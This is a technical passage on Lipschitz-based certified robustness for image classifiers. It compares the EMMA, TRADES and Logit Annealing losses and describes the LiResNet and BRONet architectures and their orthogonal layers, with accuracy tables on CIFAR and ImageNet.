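Adding ε·K_yi to every rival class's score seems the more direct way to require a certificate at radius ε, and it is older than GloRo. Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·ε times the Lipschitz constant to every score except the correct one. Leino and colleagues objected that this penalizes classes whose boundaries are far from the image. In their CIFAR-10 comparison of networks with different set-ups, Lipschitz-margin training had a certified accuracy of 38.1%, about 20 points lower than GloRo.

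EMMA is open to the same objection in principle, since it also raises distant rivals by the full amount, but the softmax gives each of them little weight. EMMA differs more from the fixed margin in how it treats images that the network gets wrong. When all pair constants are equal, the fixed margin's total Lipschitz penalty is ε·(1 − p_y), so hard or mislabelled images, which have the lowest p_y, do the most to flatten the network. At the start of training, when all the scores are nearly equal, almost every image has a low p_y, while EMMA's ε̃_i are still close to zero.

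Consistent with this account, Hu and colleagues found that a fixed margin regularizes the network more strongly and limits its capacity. To prevent underfitting, they had to use weaker data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops) or a smaller training radius. Either change could lead to robust overfitting, in which certified accuracy on new images suffers even though training continues to improve. The gap between clean and certified accuracy was notably larger than with EMMA, and overall performance was worse. They gave no figures for this comparison, so the size of EMMA's advantage is unknown.

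### TRADES and EMMA on 10, 100 and 200 classes

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with GloRo's TRADES loss on two networks, each with 12 blocks and 256 channels. One used plain convolutions and the other used linear residual blocks, and both were certified at ε = 36/255.

| Data set and network | Clean, TRADES | Clean, EMMA | Certified, TRADES | Certified, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
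| CIFAR-10, LiResNet | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100, LiResNet | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, plain | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LiResNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

For the last entry, another table in the same paper gives 30.3%. LiResNet's gain from EMMA thus grows from 0.1 points with 10 classes to 0.5 with 100 and between 1.2 and 1.5 with 200. This trend would be expected if changing rival classes were holding training back. The plain network's gains of 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points follow it less clearly. The data sets also differ in other ways, including image size and the number of images per class.

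EMMA slightly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered it by 2.2 to 3.6 points on the two larger sets. On CIFAR-100, the LiResNet trained with EMMA classified fewer images correctly but certified a larger share of those, 70% instead of 65%. In TRADES, the weight λ controls this tradeoff, and a larger λ might have produced a similar shift. Hu and colleagues report only one result per loss, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of enlarging the margin over every rival class from that of emphasizing robustness more.

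In the table, replacing plain convolutions with linear residual blocks while keeping the TRADES loss raised certified accuracy by 7.4 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 on Tiny-ImageNet. At this depth, the block accounts for almost all of the improvement on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, but on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200, the loss adds more than half as much as the block.

The argument for EMMA should apply most strongly to ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But Hu and colleagues published no comparison of TRADES and EMMA on ImageNet. They used EMMA for both their first ImageNet model and their study of how certified accuracy changes with the number of classes. EMMA's contribution to the ImageNet result therefore has to be extrapolated from the smaller datasets.

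### Certificate regularization and logit annealing

A separate line of work started from networks of orthogonal layers, whose Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1. Such a network needs no penalty on the constant, only larger margins. Singla and colleagues argued in 2022 that cross-entropy does too little to enlarge them and added a term called certificate regularization. The loss becomes

cross-entropy − γ·max(M, 0),

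where M is the margin of the correct class over its nearest rival and γ is a weight. Every correctly classified image then earns a reward in proportion to its margin, without limit.

In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the extra margin term. Its gradient jumps when an image crosses the decision boundary, which can make training unstable. Its gradient with respect to the probability of the correct class grows without limit as that probability approaches 1, so confident images can dominate a batch. Lai and colleagues also observed that networks trained with the term tended to have larger margins but lower clean accuracy.

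The second objection is right in substance, but the gradient is infinite only for some choices of variable. Training acts on the scores, and the term's gradient with respect to the correct class's score always has size γ, even when the model is already confident. For an image with a probability of 0.99 on the correct class, cross-entropy pushes that score up with a gradient of size 0.01, while certificate regularization with γ = 0.5 adds a gradient 50 times as large.

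Lai and colleagues proposed the Logit Annealing loss, or LA loss:

ℓ = −T·(1 − p_t)^β · log p_t, with p = softmax((z − ξ·y)/T).

Here z is the list of scores, y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and p_t is the probability of the correct class. The offset ξ lowers the correct score before the softmax, so the correct class must outscore a rival by ξ to receive the same probability. The temperature T controls how sharply the probabilities change with differences in score. The offset and temperature come from an earlier loss for networks of almost orthogonal layers. The factor (1 − p_t)^β, which Lai and colleagues adapted from a loss for object detection, reduces the weight of an image as its margin grows. They call this annealing, and a larger β makes it stronger. Their usual settings were T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5.

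The table below compares how strongly the losses push up the correct score when there is only one rival class. It gives the radius that each margin certifies in a network with Lipschitz constant 1, using the cruder formula with √2.

| Margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularization, γ = 0.5 | LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | none | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| 0.2 | 36/255 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
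| 0.6 | 108/255 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

The LA loss has a large gradient until the margin is well beyond what a radius of 108/255 requires, after which the gradient falls to near zero. The gradient of certificate regularization jumps at a margin of zero and is still nonzero at 2.0.

Unlike EMMA, the LA loss doesn't include a Lipschitz constant. If a network has layers with unconstrained Lipschitz constants, training could reduce the loss by scaling up all the scores, which leaves the certified radii unchanged. LiResNet has such layers, so using LA there requires some other way to control the Lipschitz bound.

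### Does limited complexity explain the benefit?

Lai and colleagues justify annealing with a theoretical argument that a Lipschitz network has a limited capacity for margins and should not spend it on images that already have enough. They measure capacity by Rademacher complexity, which expresses how well a family of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a given set of data. Their theorem concerns a margin loss that is 1 for a misclassified image, 0 for a margin of at least τ, and falls in a straight line in between. With probability 1 − δ, its average over n training images is at least

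P_e − 2R − 3√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where P_e is the network's probability of error on new images and R is the complexity. They add an upper limit on R, namely L/τ times the average length of an image, where L is the Lipschitz constant. A small L therefore limits R, a small R raises the floor under the margin loss, and the reward from certificate regularization cannot grow indefinitely.

The inequality rearranges a standard generalization bound, which limits how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. It implies that a family of functions too simple to overfit cannot have a training loss far below its error rate on new images. It does not show that a small Lipschitz constant makes that error rate high. If a network with a small L made few errors on new images, the lower bound on its training loss would also be low.

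The theorem's bound is also too loose to support the conclusion. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR image has a length of 0.5·√3,072, or about 28. With L = 1 and τ = 2, the limit on the complexity R is about 14, so the theorem subtracts about 28 from an error probability that cannot exceed 1. The resulting lower bound on the loss is far below zero, which is uninformative because the loss is never negative. A mid-grey ImageNet image has a length of about 194, which loosens the bound further at the same L and τ. The true complexity may be much smaller than the limit, but the proof does not establish that. The limit also does not shrink with more training images, because it depends on their average length.

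The experimental evidence for limited margins is better. Lai and colleagues plotted the margins of networks trained with the different losses and found no image with a margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ.

They also compared the distributions of certified radii on CIFAR-100:

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| With certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
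| LA | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

Certificate regularization raised the median radius but spread the radii and lengthened the tail of large ones, as expected from a reward that never levels off. LA achieved a slightly higher median with much less spread. Its certified accuracy was the highest of the three for radii between 0 and about 0.6, a range that includes 36/255 and 108/255 but not ε = 1.

### Tests of the LA loss

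The cleanest comparisons use LipConvNet, a small network of orthogonal layers used in many papers in this field. Lai and colleagues tested it at several widths with three kinds of orthogonal convolution. Replacing cross-entropy plus certificate regularization with LA raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by up to 1.1 points in 15 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and left it unchanged in the other. In one of these networks, LA gained 1.3 points over plain cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and rose by 1.4 on Tiny-ImageNet.

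These gains are small but consistent, though it is doubtful that annealing is responsible for them. When Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 36/255 stayed between 35.5% and 35.7%. At 108/255 it fell steadily, from 17.2% with the weakest annealing to 16.1% with the strongest. They did not report β = 0, which would have left only the offset and temperature. The offset may well account for most of the improvement over cross-entropy.

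On LiResNet, the baseline was EMMA. Lai and colleagues kept EMMA when they introduced LA. According to their implementation notes, EMMA adjusts the rivals' scores to control the Lipschitz bound, and LA replaces the final cross-entropy. The comparison thus shows what an offset and annealing add to EMMA. The LiResNet rows below are for training with additional generated images. The other rows are for BRONet, Lai and colleagues' orthogonal-layer successor to LiResNet, trained without such images.

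| Network and data set | Clean, without → with LA | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, CIFAR-10 | 87.0 → 86.7% | 78.1 → 78.1% | 53.1 → 54.2% |
| LiResNet, CIFAR-100 | 61.0 → 61.1% | 48.4 → 48.9% | 26.5 → 27.6% |
| LiResNet, ImageNet | 50.9 → 51.0% | 38.4 → 39.4% | 18.9 → 20.6% |
| BRONet (medium), CIFAR-10 | 80.5 → 81.2% | 68.9 → 69.7% | 42.7 → 40.7% |
| BRONet (large), CIFAR-10 | 81.0 → 81.6% | 70.2 → 70.6% | 43.0 → 42.5% |
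| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | 40.5 → 41.2% | 26.9 → 29.0% | 10.1 → 12.1% |

On ImageNet, LA raised certified accuracy by 1.0 point at the smaller radius and 1.7 points at the larger one, without lowering clean accuracy. One point is 500 of the 50,000 validation images, which is more than chance in the choice of test images would explain, but Lai and colleagues do not report how much results varied between training runs. The gain was similar without generated images.

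On CIFAR-10 the results are mixed. Both versions of BRONet lost certified accuracy at 108/255, the medium one by 2 points, and Lai and colleagues describe their results at large radii as less consistent. They chose the settings of the LA loss on a LipConvNet with CIFAR-100 and reused them almost everywhere, so other settings might do better on other data. As with EMMA, the clearest benefits are on data sets with many classes.

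Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used EMMA rather than LA for the next large model, *LipNeXt*. They trained networks with more than a billion parameters, following the recipe of an earlier successor to LiResNet. They tested the effects of their optimizer, spatial operations and activation function, but not of the loss. LipNeXt certified more ImageNet images than BRONet did with LA, but it had a different architecture and more than ten times as many parameters, so the comparison does not show which loss is better.

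EMMA also works differently in LipNeXt. The layers before the classifier have a fixed Lipschitz bound of 1, so the penalty on K_yi can affect only the last layer's weight vectors. EMMA therefore does little more than raise the rivals' scores, by an amount that stops growing at the target radius. LA's offset has a similar effect, but its size is fixed. Neither Lai and colleagues nor the LipNeXt paper reports a direct comparison of the two losses. Such a comparison would be most useful at ε = 1, one of LipNeXt's two ImageNet radii, because LA's advantage on CIFAR-100 ended at about 0.6.

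## The first ImageNet model and its results

Hu and colleagues combined the linear residual block and the EMMA loss in a model for full-size ImageNet photographs. Its stem turns the image into a map of features, and a backbone of linear residual blocks processes the map. A neck then condenses the map into a single vector, and the head computes the 1,000 class scores from that vector.

### From pixels to class scores

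The stem is a single convolution with a 14 × 14 kernel and stride 14. It divides a 224 × 224 image into a 16 × 16 grid of non-overlapping patches and maps each patch to 588 channels. Each patch contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 pixel values, so the output has as many entries as the image (150,528), and the stem does not have to discard any direction of the input. The same 588 × 588 matrix acts on each patch separately, so the stem's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of that matrix, which is easy to compute.

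The backbone has 12 linear residual blocks, all of which keep the feature map at 16 × 16 × 588. Each block uses 3 × 3 kernels and has 3.1 million weights, so the 12 blocks contain 37 million of the model's 51 million weights. Each block mixes a position only with its immediate neighbours, so information can travel at most 12 positions, or 168 pixels, through the backbone. The two layers of the neck then combine information from positions that are farther apart.

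The head is a linear layer with one weight vector per class. It uses last-layer normalization, which Singla and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which rescales every weight vector to length 1. If K bounds the network up to the head and θ is the angle between the weight vectors of two classes, the constant for their margin is

K_ji = K·√(2 − 2 cos θ).

This is 1.41K for perpendicular vectors, K at 60° and 0.52K at 30°, and cannot exceed 2K. The spectral norm of the whole head would be a much worse guide with this many classes. If all 1,000 vectors nearly coincided, the spectral norm would be almost √1,000, or about 32, although the differences between the scores would hardly change with the input.

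### Why the image size hardly matters to the backbone

The number of multiplications in a convolution is proportional to the number of positions in the map. One block of this backbone takes about 0.8 billion multiplications per image on a 16 × 16 map. It would take 196 times as many, about 156 billion, on a map with one position per pixel. The stem adds 0.09 billion.

If each patch is a sixteenth as wide as the image, the backbone receives a 16 × 16 map at any resolution, and only the stem needs more compute as the image grows. Patches are then 2 pixels wide for CIFAR, 4 for Tiny-ImageNet and 14 for ImageNet. But a 28 × 28 patch contains 2,352 values, so a stem with 588 channels would have to discard three quarters of the directions. Keeping them all would require a wider backbone, which would need more compute.

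Computing the Lipschitz bound also takes little computation because the map is small. Power iteration runs on a single map, which adds little to the work of processing a batch of 1,024 images.

### Training beyond the test radius

Hu and colleagues trained the model for 400 epochs in batches of 1,024 images on eight A100 GPUs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so this took some 500,000 steps. They used NAdam, a variant of the Adam optimizer that accounts for the next momentum step in each update. They combined it with Lookahead, which every few steps moves the weights partway back towards their earlier values to reduce fluctuations. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues measured 5.3 minutes per epoch for LiResNet on eight newer H100 GPUs, or about 35 hours for 400 epochs. They had to use 32-bit arithmetic because LiResNet occasionally overflowed in the faster 16-bit format.

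The radius in the EMMA loss rises from 0.1ε to 2ε over the first half of training and then stays constant. For ε = 36/255, it rises from 0.014 to 0.28. If the rise is linear, the radius passes ε at about epoch 95, so about three quarters of training uses a larger radius than the test does.

Starting with a small target keeps EMMA's penalty on the Lipschitz constant weak at first, which gives the network time to learn the classes.

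The overshoot strengthens the training signal on images that the network can already certify. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 2.0 and their pair constant is 10, which gives a certified radius of 0.2. With a target of 36/255, EMMA raises the rival's score by 1.41, leaving it 0.59 behind. Doubling the target makes EMMA raise the rival's score until the two scores are equal. This increases the downward push on the rival's score from 0.36 to 0.50 and the penalty on the Lipschitz constant from 0.05 to 0.10.

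This extra margin is useful because a network usually has smaller margins on new images than on its training images. If the training target were exactly ε, many test images would have margins slightly too small to certify at that radius. But a larger target also uses capacity on images that need no further help, and the best compromise may depend on the network. For LipNeXt, the same group used a maximum target of 1.5 times the test radius.

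### Accuracy on the validation set

The model classified 45.6% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly. For 35.0% of the images, the prediction was both correct and certified at ε = 36/255. Certifying the whole set took less than a minute. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) note in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that researchers usually test randomized smoothing on only 1% of these images because it takes so long.

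The clean accuracy is low for ImageNet. The plain network in the RepVGG experiments, which had no Lipschitz penalty, reached 72.4%, which is 27 points higher. The two networks differ in other ways too, but the gap gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost in exchange for the certificates.

More surprisingly, certified accuracy was higher than on Tiny-ImageNet, which has only 200 classes. A 12-block LiResNet trained with EMMA reached about 30% there at the same radius of 36/255. ImageNet has more training images per class, and its higher resolution probably helps as well. Enlarging two images from 64 × 64 to 224 × 224 pixels makes the ℓ2 distance between them about 3.5 times as long, because each original pixel counts about 12 times in the sum of squares. The same radius is therefore a weaker requirement on a larger image. A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, at ImageNet's resolution corresponds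 to roughly 0.04 at Tiny-ImageNet's.

Later papers list further results under the name LiResNet, but not all of them are for the same network:

| Where the figures appear | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, original model | 51 million | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| Lai and colleagues | 98 million | 36/255 | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| Same network | 98 million | 72/255 | 47.3% | 25.1% |
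| Same network | 98 million | 108/255 | 47.3% | 16.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, *LipNeXt* | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |

Lai and colleagues credit their figures to the *Recipe* paper, not the original one. The *Recipe* paper's network, CHORD LiResNet, adds eight dense layers with about 34 million weights, which explains most of the difference in size. *Recipe*'s own ImageNet result comes from training with additional generated images, while Lai and colleagues' figures are for training without them, so their figures presumably come from a new run. The gain of 0.3 points over the original is thus a comparison between two architectures and is little evidence of how much LiResNet's results vary from run to run.

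The figures for ε = 1 come from a network trained for that radius. It certifies 76% of the images it classifies correctly, almost the same share as the original model at ε = 36/255 (77%). The sevenfold increase in radius instead lowers clean accuracy by 27 points, to 18.8%. This clean figure is less certain than the certified one because it does not match the preprint of the 2023 paper.

### What "first" covers

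Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 bound for AlexNet implied deterministic robustness certificates on ImageNet, though only for radii too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues later presented their model as the first to bring such guarantees to ImageNet, a claim that is too broad if taken literally.

Useful deterministic certificates on ImageNet also existed for other kinds of perturbation. In 2020, Levine and Feizi published a defence against attackers who can change anything inside a small square patch of the image. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (2021), they certified ImageNet classifiers in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Their method resembles randomized smoothing, but it draws the noise from a finite list short enough to test in full, so the vote is exact and the certificate has no probability of error.

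An ℓ1 certificate implies only a very small ℓ2 certificate. If a perturbation spreads evenly over all 150,528 input values, its ℓ1 length is about 388 (√150,528) times its ℓ2 length. An ℓ1 radius of 4 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.01, and guaranteeing an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 would take an ℓ1 radius of about 55. Conversely, every ℓ2 certificate is also an ℓ1 certificate of at least the same radius, because a perturbation's ℓ1 length is never smaller than its ℓ2 length.

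LiResNet was the first network with useful deterministic ℓ2 certificates on ImageNet at full resolution. Gowal and colleagues had already trained a network with non-trivial deterministic certificates in 2018, but they used a version of ImageNet with smaller images, and their certificates limited the change to each pixel value rather than the ℓ2 size of the whole change. When the *Recipe* paper appeared, Hu and colleagues still knew of no other Lipschitz-based work with ImageNet results.

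Networks of orthogonal convolutions were the obvious competitors, and on CIFAR-10 they had done about as well as GloRo. Hu and colleagues explain that making a convolution orthogonal usually requires Fourier transforms of the feature maps, which take a lot of computing resources in large models. In the Fourier domain, a convolution on a 16 × 16 map with 588 channels becomes 256 separate 588 × 588 complex matrices. Symmetry makes almost half of them redundant, but the program must still make the rest orthogonal at every training step. Those remaining matrices contain about 50 million complex numbers, while the original kernel has 3.1 million weights.

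Later work supports this explanation. When Lai and colleagues tried different orthogonal convolutions in LiResNet's CIFAR layout, they had to cut the backbone from 12 layers to 6 for the Cayley transform, and to 2 for another method, to fit the network into memory. In 2025 they trained a network on ImageNet using orthogonal convolutions that need fewer computing resources, so the obstacle was the resources required rather than a failure of orthogonality on large images.

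### From 100 to 1,000 classes

Hu and colleagues also examined how much of the difficulty comes from the number of classes by training networks on subsets of ImageNet with 100 to 1,000 classes. As the number of classes increased from 100 to 1,000, certified accuracy at ε = 1 fell by about 30 percentage points, while a standard network's accuracy fell by only about 10. If the curve ends at the 14.2% in the table, certified accuracy started at about 44% and fell by about two thirds.

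This is a cleaner test than comparing CIFAR-10 with Tiny-ImageNet, because image size and the number of images per class stay about the same. Total training data grows with the number of classes, which should, if anything, help with the larger tasks.

The *LipNeXt* experiments show a similar decline in a much larger network. With one billion parameters and ε = 1, Hu and colleagues obtained 51.7% clean and 30.0% certified accuracy on 400 randomly chosen classes, compared with 40.2% and 21.1% on all 1,000. The share of correct predictions that were certified fell only from 58% to 52%, so about three quarters of the loss in certified accuracy came from additional misclassifications. The rest came from images that the network still classified correctly but could no longer certify.

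Part of the decline follows from the definition of the certified radius, because adding a rival class can reduce the radius but never increase it. A standard network also has to rank the correct class above every rival, but it can do so by any margin. Suppose each rival had an independent 0.5% chance of being too close for a certificate. The probability of certifying an image would then be 61% with 99 rivals, but only 0.7% with 999. The real decline is far smaller because most of the added classes look nothing like a given image. The loss comes from similar classes, and ImageNet has many of those, including more than 100 breeds of dog.

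Hu and colleagues also suggested that wrong labels and photographs with several objects play a part. Both problems should get worse as classes are added. For example, a photograph of one breed of dog may be labelled as another. In a random tenth of the classes, the true breed is absent about 90% of the time, so the wrong label may be the best one available. With all 1,000 classes, the label contradicts other training images. Similarly, a keyboard next to a labelled computer mouse causes trouble only when "keyboard" is also one of the classes.

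Photographs with two objects are particularly hard to certify. A good network gives both classes high scores, so the margin between them is small. A standard network can still classify the image correctly with a small margin, but a certificate at ε = 1 requires a large one. This could explain why the robust network loses more accuracy than the standard one, even if both recognize the objects equally well.

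Certification is still possible when some labels are wrong, since different photographs are nearly always more than 2ε apart, but fitting the wrong labels uses up capacity. Hu and colleagues argue in the *Recipe* paper that Lipschitz networks use much of their capacity to memorize hard images, including outliers. Their experiments with generated training images offer some support. Removing the 20% of these images whose labels looked least plausible raised certified accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.1 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, where more of the generated images did not match their labels. The filter may also have removed difficult images that were correctly labelled, so some of the gain may not come from removing wrong labels.

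However, labels and crowded photographs cannot explain the whole decline. On the same 1,000 classes and at the same radius of 1, the largest LipNeXt model certified 22.4% of the images, 8 percentage points more than LiResNet, with the same labels and no additional training images. At least 8 points of LiResNet's decline were therefore due to the network and its training. Measuring the effect of the labels would require training the same certified network on corrected labels.

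## Orthogonal layers, norm pooling and generated images

Between 2023 and 2025, certified accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 36/255 rose from 35.0% for the first model to 40.7% for a network with 86 million parameters. In their *Recipe* paper, Hu and colleagues added orthogonal dense layers and used generated images as extra training data. Lai and colleagues then changed the loss, the pooling and part of the backbone. Slightly more than half of the gain came from the generated images. The orthogonal convolutions for which Lai and colleagues named their network, BRONet, added about half a percentage point.

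### Dense layers after the backbone

LiResNet gained little from more than about a dozen blocks or 512 channels. Hu and colleagues report that even at that size it could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. They suspected that the slack that accumulates over many layers was the cause, and looked for another way to add capacity. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 after each successive change. Every network in the table was trained on a mixture of real and generated images.

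| Change to LiResNet (cumulative) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Eight dense layers before the head | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonal dense layer in the neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Eight orthogonal residual layers in place of the eight dense layers | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Better generated images, and more of them per batch | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A dense layer connects every input to every output, so one with 2,048 of each has 4.2 million weights, more than a block of the ImageNet backbone has. But it needs only 4.2 million multiplications per image, while the block needs about 800 million because it reuses its weights at 256 positions. Large dense layers tend to overfit in ordinary classifiers. Hu and colleagues found little overfitting here, which they attribute to the limit on the Lipschitz constant. Using 16 dense layers instead of eight added at most 0.4 points. They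 also tried replacing attention with layers that mix distant positions of the feature map, but these raised or lowered certified accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

### Cholesky orthogonalization

To make a dense layer orthogonal, Hu and colleagues train a free square matrix V and convert it to an orthogonal matrix W on each forward pass:

1. Compute A = VVᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between the rows of V.
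2. Find the lower triangular matrix L, with positive diagonal entries, for which LLᵀ = A. This is the Cholesky decomposition, and it exists whenever V is invertible.
3. Solve LW = V for W.

The result is orthogonal because

WWᵀ = L⁻¹VVᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = L⁻¹LLᵀ(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I.

Suppose V has the rows (3, 4) and (1, 0). Then A has the rows (25, 3) and (3, 1), and L has the rows (5, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Since L is triangular, the program can solve for W one row at a time. The first row of W is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The second is (1, 0) minus 0.6 times the first row of W, all divided by 0.8, which gives (0.8, −0.6). Both rows have length 1 and are perpendicular. This is the Gram–Schmidt process, which subtracts from each row its components along the earlier rows and then rescales it to length 1.

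The method can produce any orthogonal matrix Q, because setting V = Q makes L the identity and returns Q unchanged. Hu and colleagues apply it to I + V instead of V, so that the layer starts close to the identity, like a linear residual block. They call this a Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense (CHORD) layer, and the whole network CHORD LiResNet.

They also compared seven kinds of dense layer in the same network. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 78.1% with CHORD layers, 78.1% with another orthogonal design based on the matrix exponential, 77.2% with Cayley layers and 77.0% with ordinary dense layers under GloRo's penalty. The three designs that guarantee a Lipschitz constant of 1 without being orthogonal reached between 75.4% and 76.1%. On CIFAR-100, certified accuracy was 1.9 points higher with CHORD layers than with ordinary dense layers under GloRo's penalty. One training epoch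 on CIFAR-10 took 32 seconds with CHORD layers, 38 with Cayley layers and 51 with the matrix exponential.

Hu and colleagues kept GloRo's penalty for the convolutions, mainly because orthogonal convolutions usually need Fourier transforms, which take a lot of computation. They also argue that convolutions need orthogonality less. Power iteration needs more rounds to give a reliable training signal when its vector is longer, and they expect this to slow down large dense layers more than convolutions, which have small kernels. This second argument is doubtful because power iteration on a convolution updates a whole feature map, which has 150,528 values in the ImageNet model, compared with 2,048 for a dense layer.

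On ImageNet, CHORD LiResNet reached 49.0% clean and 38.3% certified accuracy with two million generated images. Hu and colleagues did not report a run without those images. Lai and colleagues later did, and their certified accuracy was 35.3%, only 0.3 points above the original LiResNet. The dense layers that helped so much on CIFAR therefore added very little on ImageNet by themselves. They may help more when combined with generated images, but nobody has tested this by training the original LiResNet on ImageNet with such images.

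### Reflecting a subspace

Lai and colleagues wanted an orthogonal layer cheap enough for the backbone. They started from the block reflector, a tool from numerical linear algebra. Let V be a matrix with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m and no column is a combination of the others. The layer's matrix is

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Write P for V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. This matrix projects any vector onto the subspace spanned by the columns of V. It is symmetric, and projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so P² = P. Therefore

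WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I,

and W is orthogonal. Geometrically, W splits a vector into a part inside the subspace and a part perpendicular to it, reverses the first part and leaves the second alone. Reversing one of two perpendicular parts doesn't change the length of the whole.

For V = (1, 1)ᵀ, VᵀV is 2 and every entry of VVᵀ is 1, so every entry of P is ½. Then W = I − 2P has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), so it maps (a, b) to (−b, −a). It sends (1, 1), which lies in the subspace, to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. It sends (3, 1) to (−1, −3), and both have length √10. V = (2, 2)ᵀ would give the same W because it spans the same subspace.

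The formula is the identity plus a term of rank n. The program only has to invert the n × n matrix VᵀV, and the layer has only n/m as many weights as a full matrix. If n equalled m, the subspace would be the whole space and W would always be −I, so training could not change it. Lai and colleagues used n = m/2 on ImageNet. In a test on CIFAR-100, raising n from m/8 to 3m/4 hardly changed certified accuracy, which stayed between 39.7% and 40.2% in the larger of two networks, while the time per epoch rose from 1.6 to 3.8 minutes.

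One such layer cannot represent every orthogonal map. Applying a block reflector twice returns the original input, since W² = I, so no block reflector can be a quarter turn of the plane, which gives a half turn when applied twice. Two reflectors in a row can produce a quarter turn. For example, flipping the sign of the first coordinate and then applying the matrix from the example above maps (a, b) to (−b, a). In a real network, an activation separates successive layers, so they don't combine this simply. Lai and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the restriction does little harm.

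### From matrices to convolutions

Making each small kernel orthogonal as a matrix does not make the convolution orthogonal, because the kernel's copies overlap as it slides across the image. The Fourier transform removes the overlap. It rewrites each channel of a feature map as a sum of wave patterns, and a convolution that wraps around at the edges only mixes the channels within each pattern. On an s × s map with c channels, the convolution therefore becomes s² separate c × c matrices, one for each pattern. Brau and colleagues note that any method for constraining a dense layer carries over to convolutions in this way, because the Fourier transform preserves length.

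Lai and colleagues' BRO layer (for "block reflector orthogonal") takes the Fourier transforms of the feature map and of a free kernel V. For each wave pattern it computes

W̃ = I − 2Ṽ(Ṽ*Ṽ)⁻¹Ṽ*,

where Ṽ is the transformed kernel at that pattern and * is the transpose with complex conjugation. It multiplies the channel values by W̃ and transforms the result back. Although the intermediate numbers are complex, the output is real, because the patterns come in pairs whose matrices are complex conjugates of each other.

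The matrix inverse also spreads out the kernel, so even when V covers only 3 × 3 positions, the convolution it defines can span the whole feature map. Applying such a kernel directly would take too much computation, so the layer uses Fourier transforms at inference as well as during training.

BRO's low rank saves time mainly compared with LOT, an orthogonal convolution that approximates a matrix square root in many steps. In small networks on CIFAR-100, LOT took three to nearly five times as long to train as BRO. SOC, which approximates a matrix exponential with repeated convolutions, trained about as fast as BRO but took six to eight times as long to classify images. LOT and SOC also have numerical weaknesses that can affect whether certificates are valid.

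Only some of BRONet's layers are orthogonal. On ImageNet, the stem and the six convolutions after it remain under the Lipschitz penalty, because Lai and colleagues found that more flexible early layers trained better. Eight BRO convolutions follow, then the pooling layer, then dense layers with Cholesky orthogonalization.

### Pooling by length

The network has to shrink the feature map between the convolutions and the dense layers. LiResNet uses a learned linear layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. This layer's output has fewer dimensions than its input, so it discards some input directions, which are the same for every image. BRONet instead divides the map into patches and replaces the values in each patch with their ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

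This ℓ2-norm pooling preserves the length of its input, because the squares of the patch lengths add up to the square of the total length. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, since the lengths of two patches a and b can't differ by more than the length of a − b. But it does not preserve all distances. For example, the patch (3, 4) has length 5. Stretching it to (3.3, 4.4) moves it by 0.5 and raises the output by the same amount, while rotating it to (4, 3) moves it by 1.41 and leaves the output at 5.

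Norm pooling also discards information, but the direction in which changes pass through at full size depends on the image. Its gradient for each patch has length 1 unless the patch is all zeros, and Anil and colleagues wanted this property in every layer. But a linear layer that reduces dimensions can also pass gradients back at full length, so norm pooling's advantage over the learned layer was found by experiment and doesn't follow from the theory.

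### What each change added on ImageNet

Lai and colleagues started from CHORD LiResNet, without generated images, and introduced their changes one at a time:

| Network (changes are cumulative) | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
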